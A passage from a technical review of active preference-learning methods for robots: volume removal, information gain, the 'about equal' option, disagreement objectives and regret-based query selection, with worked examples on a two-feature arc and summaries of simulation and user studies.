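The clipped curve can also be used to score queries B and C, though these scores are calculated, not published. Under the logistic model, a person is 99% certain when the reward gap is ln 99, or about 4.6. At that gap, the clipped curve cuts the belief in weights that disagree with the answer to 1/99 of its previous value and leaves the belief in weights that agree unchanged. Either answer to query B removes 0.5 × 98/99, or about 0.495, of the total belief. For query C, the less helpful answer removes about 0.30. The clipped curve therefore ranks the queries sensibly, with B first, C second and the empty query A last. It also separates the two questions about speed, giving the wide pair a score of about 0.45 and the narrow pair about 0.09.

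Whether a robot using volume removal favors empty questions depends on which curve its objective uses. With the clipped curve, the robot avoids the empty question, but the guarantee for greedy volume removal no longer applies.

The problem also disappears if people never make mistakes. The weights then determine the answer, so the robot is uncertain about the answer only because it is uncertain about the weights. Volume removal and information gain agree in this setting because both rank questions by how evenly they split the belief. An identical pair has no preferred answer here, so the robot can discard it before asking. Volume removal came from this errorless setting and is sound there, but it fails when the logistic model adds uncertainty that no question can remove.

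### Letting the person say "about equal"

*Asking Easy Questions* tests a repair that adds a third answer, "About Equal", for pairs the person can't separate. The model has a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − w·ψ))

P(second) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + w·ψ))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(first) × P(second)

When δ is zero, the third answer has probability zero and the model reduces to the logistic model. When the first trajectory is better by exactly δ, the person picks it half the time, and most of the rest of the time says that the two are about equal.

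The simulations set δ to 1. For an identical pair, each trajectory then has a 27% chance of being chosen, and "about equal" has a 46% chance. The expected removal is 1 − (0.27² + 0.27² + 0.46²), or about 0.64. The maximum with three answers is 2/3, so the identical pair is no longer a global optimum.

The identical pair still outscores a good question. A clean even split, in which everyone is certain of their answer, scores only 0.50 because nobody uses the third answer. Questions score highest, at 2/3, when the robot expects all three answers equally often. This happens, for example, in an even split where everyone's reward gap is about 1.3. People then pick the trajectory they prefer 58% of the time, say "about equal" 33% of the time and pick the other trajectory 9% of the time. The third answer moves the optimum from an empty question to a fairly hard one, and the objective still rewards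 the person's uncertainty. At one threshold, δ = ln 2 (about 0.69), the identical pair makes all three answers equally likely and is a global optimum again.

In simulations with 100 randomly drawn reward functions in four tasks, volume removal learned faster with the "about equal" option than without it. The paper attributes this to the identical pair no longer being an optimum, but part of the benefit comes from the answers themselves. When the trajectories differ, the robot learns from "about equal" that w lies near the hyperplane w·ψ = 0. In a separate test, the robot learned more slowly in three of the four tasks when it discarded these answers. Simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers when they had the option. A robot that chose questions by information gain benefited too, even when it didn't know each user's δ.

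### Asking about weights that disagree

Another approach excludes similar pairs from the start. Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, wanted to simulate how air taxis would land. No air taxis were in service to supply data, so they planned to ask an expert which of two simulated landings looked more realistic. The three unknown weights were the penalties for jerk, for acceleration and for speed near the ground.

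Their disagreement objective chooses two weight vectors, w₁ and w₂, from the samples of the belief so as to maximise

p(w₁) × p(w₂) + μ × |w₁ − w₂|.

The product is larger for weight vectors that are more probable given the answers so far, the distance is larger for vectors that are farther apart, and μ sets the balance between the two. A planner then computes the best landing policy for each vector, and the expert compares landings that start from the same positions. Each policy is the best one for its own weights, so the two vectors should imply different answers whenever the policies differ.

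In APReL, Bıyık and colleagues present this method as a remedy for the similar trajectories that volume removal produces. Katz and colleagues instead wanted every question to show a plausible landing, which optimising trajectories for volume removal does not guarantee. In their results, the method learned poorly when μ was small, probably because the chosen weights were too close together to make an informative question. Performance improved as μ rose, up to about 500.

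With μ tuned, the method approached the true weights faster than an alternative that looked for the pair of weights whose dividing hyperplane split the samples most evenly. Both converged after about 40 questions, which Katz and colleagues estimate would take an expert roughly 15 minutes to answer. A program answered the questions using a hidden set of weights, so the results do not show how an expert would have done.

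Two weight vectors that are far apart don't always make a clear question, because they can lead to the same best behaviour. The expert would then see two identical sets of landings. Katz and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing the aircraft's possible actions so that small changes in the weights would change the policy. The objective also doesn't measure how evenly the answer would split the belief.

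Katz and colleagues tested how well the method handled mistakes by making the simulated expert choose the worse policy at a fixed rate. The method worked at error rates of 10% and 20%, but not 30%. This test can't show whether distant weights make questions easier, because the error rate was the same for every question. Katz and colleagues point out that a real expert would err more often when the two policies were similar.

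## The case for information gain

Under the logistic model, volume removal scores a question partly on how unsure the person would be about her own answer. Information gain instead measures the expected drop in the entropy of the robot's belief about the reward weights. For a comparison, this equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when answering.

### Measuring what an answer would teach

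Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a person picks trajectory A with probability p, the entropy of her answer is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. The belief over weights also has an entropy, H(w), which falls as the belief narrows. After an answer q it becomes H(w | q). The robot has to pick the question before it hears the answer, so it averages over the answers it might get:

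information gain = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q)].

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, point out two problems with computing the gain this way. The entropy of a belief in many dimensions is hard to estimate from samples without bias. The robot would also need a separate updated belief for every candidate question and every possible answer, which for half a million pairs means a million updates per question asked. They avoid both problems by rearranging the formula:

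1. The gain equals the average, over weights and answers, of log₂ [P(w | q) / P(w)].
2. By Bayes' rule, P(w | q) / P(w) = P(q | w) / P(q), so the robot can work with probabilities of answers instead of probabilities of weights.
3. Splitting the logarithm leaves the entropy of the answer as the robot predicts it, minus the average entropy of the answer for someone whose weights are w.

The result is

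information gain = H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)].

With M weight vectors sampled from the belief, *Asking Easy Questions* estimates this as

(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | w) log₂ [ M P(q | w) / Σ_w′ P(q | w′) ],

where the outer sum runs over the possible answers and the others over the samples. Take the earlier belief, split equally between someone who picks A 90% of the time and someone who picks it 30% of the time. The robot expects A with probability 60%, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The two people's own entropies average 0.675 bits. The question is therefore worth 0.296 bits. The calculation takes about as much work as volume removal, because both need only P(q | w) for each sample.

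The criterion is much older; Houlsby and colleagues trace it to Lindley in 1956. Others, including MacKay in 1992, had proposed using it in its original form. Houlsby and colleagues named their version Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement because a question scores well when the weight vectors in the belief each confidently predict an answer but their predictions disagree. *Asking Easy Questions* cites them among work outside preference learning, although they had already extended the method to comparisons between pairs of items, using a flexible reward function instead of a weighted sum.

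They also describe maximum entropy sampling, an older method that omits the second term and keeps only H(q). The omission is harmless when every question is equally noisy, because the second term is then constant. When the noise varies, the method can keep asking questions whose answers are nearly random. For two trajectories under the logistic model, volume removal ranks questions exactly as maximum entropy sampling does, because both scores peak when the predicted chance of choosing either trajectory is 50% and fall symmetrically on either side.

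### Bits for the three queries

For the three queries that showed where volume removal goes wrong, the entropies in bits are:

| Query | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: identical trajectories | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B: 50/50 split, 99% certain | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| C: 70/30 split, 99% certain | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.81 |

Volume removal ranks the empty query level with B, but information gain ranks it last. A pair of identical options scores zero, and no question can score lower, so it is always among the worst choices.

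Information gain also distinguishes the household robot's two questions about how fast to move. Asking whether a person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s gives about 0.007 bits, while asking about 2.5 or 7.5 m/s gives 0.74 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

A question can be easy to answer and still have little information gain. If one trajectory ends in a crash and everyone would reject it, the person is almost certain of the answer, but so is the robot, and the answer provides almost no information.

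On the two-feature arc, with w of length 1, the question ψ = (1, −1) splits the 90 degrees in half but gives only 0.06 bits, because the rewards of the two trajectories differ by at most 1. Scaling it to (5, −5) raises that to 0.57 bits. The question ψ = (−1, 2.4) splits the arc unevenly but gives 0.14 bits, more than twice as much as (1, −1), since most people would find it easier to answer.

This also shows why questions become less useful as learning goes on. Once the arc has shrunk to between 22.6° and 45°, the halving question ψ = (−1, 1.5) yields about 0.007 bits, because a user with weights anywhere in that arc would be nearly indifferent between the two trajectories. The robot can learn more from an answer only by finding trajectories whose features differ in the same proportion but by larger amounts, and its dynamics limit how large those differences can be.

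### Simulated users

*Asking Easy Questions* compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: controlling an artificial linear system with six state variables and three controls, driving alongside another car, tossing a capsule-shaped object into baskets, and reaching past an obstacle with the arm of a Fetch mobile robot. For each task, Bıyık and his co-authors drew 100 random weight vectors of length 1 and simulated a person for each one. Both methods chose from a pool of 500,000 pairs generated with random controls.

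These simulated people made many mistakes. The features were scaled to have a variance of 1 under random controls. If the features varied independently, a simulated person would pick the trajectory she liked less in roughly a quarter of randomly drawn questions.

The alignment score in this study is the cosine averaged over 100 samples from the belief, as in Mirenzi and Admoni's version. On this measure, learning was faster with information gain than with volume removal in all four tasks, with or without the "About Equal" answer. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain, most clearly in the early questions. However, they gave only slightly fewer wrong answers than with random questions. Much of information gain's advantage in ease therefore comes from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects.

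The fixed pool might have prevented volume removal from making its worst choices. In a further test on three of the tasks, excluding Fetch, an optimiser generated the questions instead, and information gain again performed better.

These comparisons used the logistic version of volume removal. Subtracting the person's uncertainty worked better than ignoring it, but the results don't show how much of the gain a simpler fix, such as the clipped curve, would have achieved.

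### What people made of the questions

Fifteen people then answered questions in the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 answered questions about a physical Fetch robot. To help them answer consistently, each person first ranked the features, which were described in plain language. They then answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

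After every question, participants rated how easy it was to choose, from 1 to 7, and said whether they could tell the two options apart. They rated information gain's questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several questions whose options participants couldn't tell apart, and information gain largely avoided such questions. This difference was significant for driving and tossing, but the paper doesn't claim that it was for the physical robot.

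The two-sample t-test used on the ease ratings assumes that the two sets came from separate groups, but the same people gave both. The exact p-value therefore matters less than the fact that the difference went in the same direction in every task.

For driving and tossing, each person watched two trajectories at the end, one optimised for the weights learned through information gain and the other for those learned through volume removal. They significantly preferred the first (p < 0.05). This is the most useful result in the study, because nobody knows a real person's true weights, so researchers can't compute an alignment score or count wrong answers. However, only 15 people took part, and each compared one pair of trajectories per task after answering 15 questions from each method.

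The journal version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, reports the same comparisons and reaches the same conclusions. It adds a study in which 15 people trained a Fetch robot with one demonstration, which set the starting belief, and 15 volume removal questions. Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out. The paper presents this last comment as a sign that volume removal's questions can be difficult.

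The journal version also mentions a drawback of easy questions. Later work by Habibian and colleagues found that questions chosen by information gain may lead people to think the robot hasn't understood what it has already learned. For example, a person who has made it clear that she dislikes speeding may reasonably wonder why the robot still shows her a fast trajectory. The robot may be using the speed only to make the choice easy, but she can't tell.

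### The guarantee that was claimed and withdrawn

Information gain, like volume removal, chooses questions greedily, and *Asking Easy Questions* claims that this is nearly optimal. Its theorem states that, if the questions come from a finite set and sampling errors are ignored, greedy selection with log(1/ε) times as many questions is at least 1 − ε times as informative as the optimal sequence.

Such a guarantee would be much stronger than the one for volume removal. With the same number of questions as the best plan, a greedy robot would gain at least 63% as many bits. If the best plan halved the space ten times, the greedy robot would gain at least 6.3 bits, leaving at most about 1.3% of the space. Under the volume removal guarantee, it could leave 37%.

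The one-step proof applies the classical result for greedy selection of submodular functions to mutual information, which is submodular. The journal version drops the theorem and states that information gain has no theoretical guarantee, "as it is only submodular, but not adaptive submodular". Its abstract still calls the questions "theoretically optimal". *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) cites the journal version for the more careful statement that no guarantee is known.

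*Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that information gain is not submodular in general. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and you want to know whether they match. Seeing one coin doesn't help you, but seeing both gives you the answer, so the second observation is worth more than the first. The same paper proves that information gain is submodular when the observations satisfy certain independence conditions. Answers to comparisons satisfy them because they are assumed to be independent given the weights.

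What remains is the difference between averaging over answers and looking at one answer. Consider a robot that knows its user is one of four equally likely drivers:

- two like speed, and of these one wants the left lane and the other the right, while neither cares about the gap to the car ahead
- two dislike speed, and of these one wants a large gap and the other a small one, while neither cares about the lane.

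The robot can show three pairs, one differing only in speed, one only in lane and one only in gap. Every driver answers the speed question according to their taste 89% of the time, so it is worth 0.5 bits. The lane question is also worth 0.5 bits, because the first two drivers always answer it according to their taste and the others answer at random. The gap question is worth 0.5 bits too.

If the robot asks about speed and the person picks the faster trajectory, the value of the lane question rises from 0.5 to 0.89 bits, because she now probably has a view on lanes. The value of the gap question falls to 0.11 bits. If she picks the slower trajectory, the two values swap. Averaged over both answers, the lane question is still worth 0.5 bits, and submodularity constrains only this average. Adaptive submodularity fails here because it requires that a question's value never rise after any particular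 answer.

A robot that can choose its second question after hearing the first answer benefits from that rise. If it asks about speed first and then about lane or gap, whichever now matters, it gains 1.39 bits, compared with 1.0 for any two questions chosen in advance. But all three questions are worth the same at the outset, so a greedy robot might start with lane, and its best second question would then bring the total to only 1.0 bits. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* notes more generally that greedy selection is not necessarily within a constant factor of the best adaptive plan.

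The 2019 theorem still holds if "the optimal sequence" means the best list of k questions fixed before any answers arrive. At any stage, whatever the answers so far, the questions on that list are together worth no more than the sum of their separate values. So at least one of them must add at least 1/k of what the whole list could still add, and the greedy choice is at least as good as that one. Repeating this argument k times gives the 63% figure, on average over the answers. The theorem fails if the greedy choices are compared with the best plan that adapts to the answers, which is the benchmark in the guarantee for volume removal.

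Greedy questioning may still do well without this proof. When people never err, choosing questions by information gain amounts to the halving rule. For that case, *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) cites a result that the expected number of questions is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. For a million equally likely candidates, that factor is about 15.

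*Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (Chen, Hassani and Krause, 2016) reports an earlier result that greedy information gain is near-optimal for noisy answers that are independent given the target. Answers to comparisons are usually assumed to be independent in this way, so "no known guarantee" is probably too strong. However, the paper considers targets with finitely many possible values, and none of the reward-learning papers discussed here works out what the result implies for continuous weights.

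Greedy information gain can fail badly when the same independence assumption doesn't hold. Golovin and colleagues consider a learner that only needs to know which class the truth belongs to, and so chooses tests by how much information they give about the class. With n candidates, this learner in some cases needs on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the optimal strategy, because some tests are useful only in combination. For such problems, Chen and colleagues replace information gain with a score that has a performance guarantee. The score puts a weight on each pair of candidates that the learner still needs to tell apart, and test results multiply these weights down.

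An earlier version of their score had the same flaw as volume removal. In an example with three candidates, it scored a pure coin flip higher (0.18) than a noiseless, informative test (0.112). They fixed this by subtracting an offset that gives a useless test a score of zero. Their guarantee requires each test's error rate to be the same whatever the truth is, but under the logistic model the error rate depends on the person's weights.

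### When to stop asking

Every question takes up the person's time, and eventually another one isn't worth asking. *Asking Easy Questions* gives each question Q a cost c(Q), measured in bits, and has the robot choose the question with the largest information gain minus cost. The robot should stop when this difference is negative for every question. The cost could be constant, or it could be higher for questions that take longer, repeat earlier ones or are hard to interpret.

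The paper's argument that this is optimal runs as follows:

1. The information from a series of questions is the sum of what each one adds to those before it.
2. By submodularity, a later question adds no more after the earlier answers than it would if the robot asked it now.
3. No question asked now has a positive value, so no series of k + 1 questions can be worth more than k + 1 times the best current value, which is negative.
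4. In the other direction, if some question has a value of zero or more, asking it loses nothing on average.

Like the guarantee, the second step holds for a series of questions fixed in advance, but the robot picks each question after hearing the previous answer. Suppose each question in the four-driver example costs 0.6 bits. The best single question gains 0.5 bits, for a value of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the robot stops under the rule. Yet asking about speed and then about lane or gap, depending on the answer, gains 1.39 bits at a cost of 1.2. The journal version withdraws the guarantee but keeps this theorem and its proof.

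In practice the rule is a sensible approximation. The example depends on the robot having only three pairs to show. If it could also show a pair that differed in both lane and gap, everyone would have a firm preference, the answer would provide 1 bit of information, and the robot would correctly keep asking.

The journal version notes that adapting the rule to volume removal is not trivial. One obstacle is that identical pairs keep the best available score at 0.50 no matter how much the robot has learned.

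To test the rule, the 2019 authors used a cost that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature. With i the feature in which the two trajectories differ most,

c(Q) = ε − |ψ_i| + max over the other features j of |ψ_j|.

For each of 100 simulated people, they found the ε that would have stopped the questions once alignment levelled off, then tested the average of these values on 100 new simulated people. Stopping by the rule gave close to the best total of information minus cost in all four tasks, and a constant cost gave similar results. A designer with real users can't tune ε this way, because it requires knowing the true weights, and must instead decide how many bits of information justify a minute of a user's time.

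### If the person does not fit the model

The strength of information gain is that it accounts for how unsure a person would be, but it relies on the choice model to estimate this. *Asking Easy Questions* acknowledges that its approach "is limited by the accuracy of this model".

If people answer query B correctly 80% of the time instead of 99%, the question yields 0.28 bits, not 0.92. A robot that assumes 99% would overrate the question and then put too much trust in the answer. A robot using volume removal would also trust the answer too much, since it updates its belief with the same model.

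A wrong noise level can change which question the robot picks. For a noisy user on the arc, the lopsided question ψ = (−1, 2.4) gives 0.14 bits and the even one, ψ = (1, −1), gives 0.06. For a user who never makes mistakes, the lopsided question gives 0.81 bits and the even one gives 1. A robot that overestimates its user's noise can therefore choose the question with more contrast when the even one would give more information.

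The authors reply that the robot can also learn the choice model, whose parameters might include the perception threshold δ and the rationality coefficient β. The appendix offers two methods. The first averages the information gain about w over the possible values of these parameters, which is slow because it needs a new set of weight samples for each value. The second treats the parameters as unknowns alongside w and maximises the information about all of them together. It is faster, but the robot uses some of its questions to learn about δ or β for their own sake.

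Neither is quite the quantity the robot needs. The first measures how much an answer would reveal about w if the robot already knew δ and β. Houlsby and colleagues call parameters like δ and β nuisance parameters. Their formula averages them out of the predicted answers before computing the entropies, which gives the information about w when δ and β are unknown. After this averaging, however, answers from the same person are no longer independent given w, because each also reflects how careful she is, so the argument for submodularity no longer applies.

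The faster method also produced the earlier finding that the "About Equal" answer helps even a robot that doesn't know δ. Each of the 100 simulated people in that test had a threshold δ between 0 and 2, and a robot that knew the threshold learned faster still. The test addresses the reply only in part, because it did not vary β and every simulated person followed the assumed formula with some value of δ.

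Real people may not answer as the formula predicts. In the pilot by Basu and colleagues, reliability seemed to depend partly on the question, which a single β per person cannot represent. To handle this, *Asking Easy Questions* suggests putting extra weight on the person's uncertainty in the objective, or using the cost that favours differences in one feature, but leaves both to future work.

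## The case for asking where a mistake would cost most

Information gain gives every bit about the weights equal value. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, object that a person sees only the robot's behaviour, not its weights, and that many different weights can produce the same behaviour. Once all the plausible weights lead to the same behaviour, more questions take up her time without improving what the robot does, even if they teach it more about the weights.

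They found this pattern in the driving simulator, where they compared 3,000 random weight vectors with one user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly over their range, but the errors in the resulting driving clustered around a few values, even though the car's controls are continuous.

### Three trajectories on the arc

On the two-feature arc, which runs from caring only about distance (0°) to caring only about speed (90°), suppose trajectory A hangs back, with φ = (1, 0), trajectory B is fast, with φ = (0, 1), and trajectory C is a compromise, with φ = (0.6, 0.6). The car can produce other trajectories, but none of them is best for anyone. For people with weights of length 1, the rewards are:

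| Trajectory | Person at 0° | Person at 45° | Person at 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| C (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| B (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

C becomes better than A when 0.6(cos θ + sin θ) exceeds cos θ, which happens when tan θ > 2/3, or when θ is above about 33.7°. By symmetry, B becomes better than C when θ is above about 56.3°.

Now suppose the robot's belief covers only 0° to 30°. A question comparing (0.6, 0) with (0.5, 0.37) splits that belief in half at about 15°. If the person hardly ever errs, the answer gives nearly one bit of information. But A is the best trajectory everywhere from 0° to 30°, so the car will drive the same way whatever she answers.

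### Ruling out regions with the same best trajectory

The same team took the first step with an earlier method, in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2019). An equivalence region is the set of all weights that share one optimal trajectory. The arc above has three regions, which meet at 33.7° and 56.3°.

Their robot drives through an industrial facility where a user has drawn traffic rules on a map, such as one-way roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The user may accept a broken rule if it saves enough time, but can't easily say exactly how much. A route's cost is its travel time plus a penalty for each rule, equal to the rule's weight times how much the route violates it. Because travel time has a fixed weight, doubling every penalty can change the best route, so the length of w matters. For the same reason,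 the cuts need not pass through the origin.

The robot assigns a probability to each region of weights and assumes that each answer fits the user's weights with probability p. When the user prefers route P to route Q, the robot multiplies a region's probability by p if all its weights favour P, by 1 − p if they all favour Q, and by 1/2 if some favour P and others favour Q. The value of p can be the same for every question, and the robot's estimate converges to the right region as long as p is above one half and the questions keep testing every rival region. The robot then picks the question expected to remove the most probability, summed over the regions. One of the two routes in each question is the user's favourite so far, so the robot can drive it while the questions continue.

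Wilde and colleagues tested the method on three sets of rules, with 26, 41 and 52 constraints. They compared it with volume removal, adapted to choose from the same sampled routes. With 30 questions and a simulated user who erred about one time in ten, 70% of the trials converged on the right region, compared with 40% for volume removal. They attribute this to regions differing greatly in size, so that volume removal can cut away a lot of weight space while hardly changing the probability of any region. In a second test, with users who erred one time in five regardless of the question, these rates fell to 42% and 20%.

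The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of rules, so finding them all is intractable and the robot works with a sample. Another problem is that a cut through a region gives no information about that region. On the arc, suppose the three regions start out equally likely and p is 0.9. Asking about A and B cuts at 45°, through the middle of C's region. If the person picks A, the probability of A's region rises to 60% and that of B's region falls to 7%, but C's region stays at 33%. In the 2019 experiments, the robot made little progress when most of the cuts ran through the true region. The 2020 paper adds that in some problems every available question changes the belief in only a few regions, which makes learning slow, much as in Nowak's example of candidates that can only be checked one by one.

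The method also counts regions regardless of how different their trajectories are. It treats two routes that differ by a second of travel time as no less distinct than a safe route and a terrible one, so the robot may ask questions just to tell the two similar routes apart.

### What a wrong guess costs

Regret replaces this yes-or-no distinction with an amount. Suppose the robot acts on weights w_P, whose best trajectory is P, but the person's weights are w_Q, whose best trajectory is Q. For tasks with costs, Wilde and colleagues define the regret as a ratio:

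r(w_P, w_Q) = (cost of P under w_Q) / (cost of Q under w_Q).

A ratio of 1.5 means that the person bears 50% more cost than she needed to. For tasks with rewards, they use 1 minus the corresponding ratio of rewards. A later version, from Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, uses a difference:

R(w_P, w_Q) = w_Q·φ(Q) − w_Q·φ(P).

If the robot acts on 0° and the person is at 45°, it drives A when she wanted C. The regret is 0.85 − 0.71 = 0.14 as a difference and 0.17 in the ratio version. If the robot instead drives C for someone at 0°, both versions give 0.40. Regret therefore depends on which of the two weight vectors is the true one.

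Doubling all the weights doubles the difference but leaves the ratio unchanged. However, the ratio gives misleading results when rewards are negative. If the best trajectory has a reward of −1 and the chosen one −2, then 1 − (−2)/(−1) is −1, so the worse trajectory appears to have negative regret. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, note that one has to invert the ratio for negative rewards and normalise it when rewards can take either sign.

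### Choosing the pair with the largest regret

The 2020 algorithm looks for two weight vectors that are both plausible and would be costly to confuse:

1. The robot draws a fixed set of weight vectors, 200 in the driving experiments, and plans the best trajectory for each.
2. For every pair of vectors, it adds the regrets in both directions, r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P), and multiplies this symmetric regret by its belief in w_P and its belief in w_Q.
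3. It shows the person the trajectories P and Q from the highest-scoring pair.
4. It multiplies the belief in every vector that agrees with the answer by p and the belief in every other vector by 1 − p, then returns to step 2. In the experiments p was 0.85.

After the last question, the robot averages the weights over its belief and carries out the trajectory with the highest reward under the average weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum, this trajectory also has the highest average reward over the belief.

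Multiplying by the belief stops the robot from returning to extreme weights that earlier answers have made unlikely. If people always answered correctly, the robot could instead search all the weights consistent with their answers. That optimisation problem is non-convex and generally hard, so Wilde and colleagues sample in that case too.

On the arc, with all 90 degrees equally likely and regret measured as a difference, the highest-scoring pair of weights is 0° and 90°, with a symmetric regret of 2, so the robot asks about A and B. If the person never errs and picks A, her weights lie below 45°. The highest-scoring pair is now 0° and 45°, so the robot asks about A and C, which cuts the arc at 33.7°, where the best trajectory changes. Whichever she picks, the regret among the remaining weights is zero, so two questions are enough to settle how to drive, although as much as 33.7° of the arc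 may remain. A robot that halved the arc each time would have made its second cut at 22.5°. If her weights lay above that, it still wouldn't know whether she wanted A or C.

The score resembles the disagreement objective of Katz and colleagues, but it measures the regret from mistaking one weight vector for another instead of the distance between them. If two distant vectors share a best trajectory, regret measured as a difference gives the pair a score of zero.

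The cost ratio equals 1, not 0, when nothing is lost. Suppose the likeliest vector has a belief of 0.02, and a rival has a belief of 0.01 and a ratio of 1.5 in each direction. The likeliest vector paired with the rival scores 0.02 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.0006, but paired with itself it scores 0.02 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0008. A robot that followed the formula would therefore show the same route twice, an uninformative question that volume removal can also select. Subtracting 1 from each ratio fixes this.

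Wilde and colleagues argue that high-regret questions are also easy to answer, because each trajectory is much worse than the other for some people. This holds for people whose weights are near w_P or w_Q, but someone whose weights are at 45° is indifferent between A and B and prefers C to both. The score also doesn't measure how evenly the answer would split the belief, so the robot can pick a question whose answer it could mostly predict.

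### Minimax regret, the older idea

Researchers on automated decision aids used regret to choose questions well before roboticists did. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, begin by observing that a person's utility function is often too large and complex to elicit in full, so the software has to decide without knowing all of it. In *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues studied product configuration and similar problems. They found that a question-selection method based on theory could provably reduce regret quickly, but that heuristics needed far fewer questions in practice.

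Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, brought the idea to sequential decisions, where an agent moves between states and collects a reward for each action. They define minimax regret in three stages:

1. The regret of a policy under one reward function is how much worse it does than the best policy for that function.
2. The maximum regret of a policy is its regret under whichever remaining reward function makes it look worst.
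3. The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy achieves.

If the minimax regret is δ, no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than δ, whatever the true reward is. On the arc, before any questions, A could lose 1.00 (if the person's weights are at 90°), B could also lose 1.00, and C could lose at most 0.40, so C is the cautious choice. Once the first answer confines the weights to below 45°, A can lose at most 0.14, so it becomes the cautious choice. A person willing to accept a loss of 0.14 could stop after that one question.

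This approach gives a guarantee and a reason to stop asking, both of which the maximum regret method for robots lacks. However, it treats answers as hard constraints, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. Computing the exact minimax regret also takes a mixed-integer program that is practical only for small problems, though a linear approximation came close to the exact value.

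Their questions asked whether the reward for one action in one state was at least some number b. They compared two ways of choosing the action and state. The first always halved the widest remaining interval. The second weighted each interval by how often that action would be taken in that state by the current best policy or by the policy that could outperform it by the most. They tried both on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each.

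The regret-based method brought regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, even though the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length at the end. Halving the widest interval determined the reward much more precisely, shrinking that total to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. In a second problem, about allocating computing resources to servers, regret fell almost to zero after the regret-based method had asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards.

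### Tests with simulated drivers and a mobile robot

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain in three simulated tasks. Driver is the familiar four-feature task. Extended Driver adds more features, such as minimum speed, sideways movement and closest approach to the other car. In Mobile, a robot crosses an area with 18 zones that a user has marked as desirable or undesirable, and must learn 19 weights, one for each zone and one for travel time.

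Each experiment consisted of 200 runs of ten questions. The simulated people made errors according to a logistic model. The information gain method used the same model to update its belief, to the extent that the original implementation did. The regret method assumed a flat 15% error rate, so its model of the person was less accurate.

They measured two kinds of error. Weight error is half of 1 minus the alignment score, so it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for opposite directions. Path error is the relative loss in reward, or increase in cost, for the person when the robot acts on the learned weights.

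In Driver, information gain had a smaller and more consistent weight error than maximum regret. Its path error was slightly lower after the last two questions, while maximum regret's was lower between the second and the eighth. Overall, the two methods produced equally good driving despite the difference in weight error.

Maximum regret ended with lower path error than information gain when there were more features. In Extended Driver, neither method reduced the weight error much. Information gain had the lower path error at first, but it stopped improving after about six questions and ended with a median of about 0.05. Maximum regret brought the mean and median path error close to zero by question eight. In Mobile, the weight errors were equally large. Maximum regret found the best route in nearly all runs after five questions, whereas information gain still had a mean path error of about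 0.15 after eight.

Maximum regret may look better on Mobile than it would on other tasks. Mobile has 19 weights, but each start and goal had only 5 to 32 distinct optimal routes in the sample, and five questions that each rule out half the routes are enough to identify one of 32. Information gain chose from the same routes, so good questions were available to it too. But it selected questions to learn all 19 weights, when the robot only had to take the right one of a few routes.

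Maximum regret also produced easier questions, even though it ignores difficulty, which information gain is designed to account for. In Driver, the simulated person had an average probability of 0.94 of picking the trajectory she preferred with maximum regret and 0.84 with information gain. In Extended Driver the figures were 0.96 and 0.92, and in Mobile both were 0.99.

The advantage did not reappear in the 2021 paper. Wilde and colleagues used a ten-feature version of Driver in which both methods chose from the same 200 trajectories, each optimal for some weights. When simulated people could answer "first", "second" or "about equal", alignment after 20 questions was 0.77 with information gain and 0.67 with maximum regret, but the trajectories learned with each method earned 97% of the best possible reward. When people answered on a slider instead, alignment rose to 0.86 with information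 gain and 0.76 with maximum regret, and both methods earned all of the available reward.

Sharing the trajectories probably doesn't explain the tie, because the 2020 paper reports that giving information gain optimal trajectories didn't change its results. The 2021 test also used different features, a different model of human error and twice as many questions. The extra questions may have let information gain catch up, or the 2020 gap may depend on details of the set-up. Either way, the evidence that maximum regret leads to better behaviour comes mainly from two simulated tasks in one paper.

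### Does good behaviour carry over to a new situation?

Path error covers only one situation, but the weights apply wherever the features do. A robot that has learned only that a person prefers to stay behind one car on one road may not know what she wants at the next junction.

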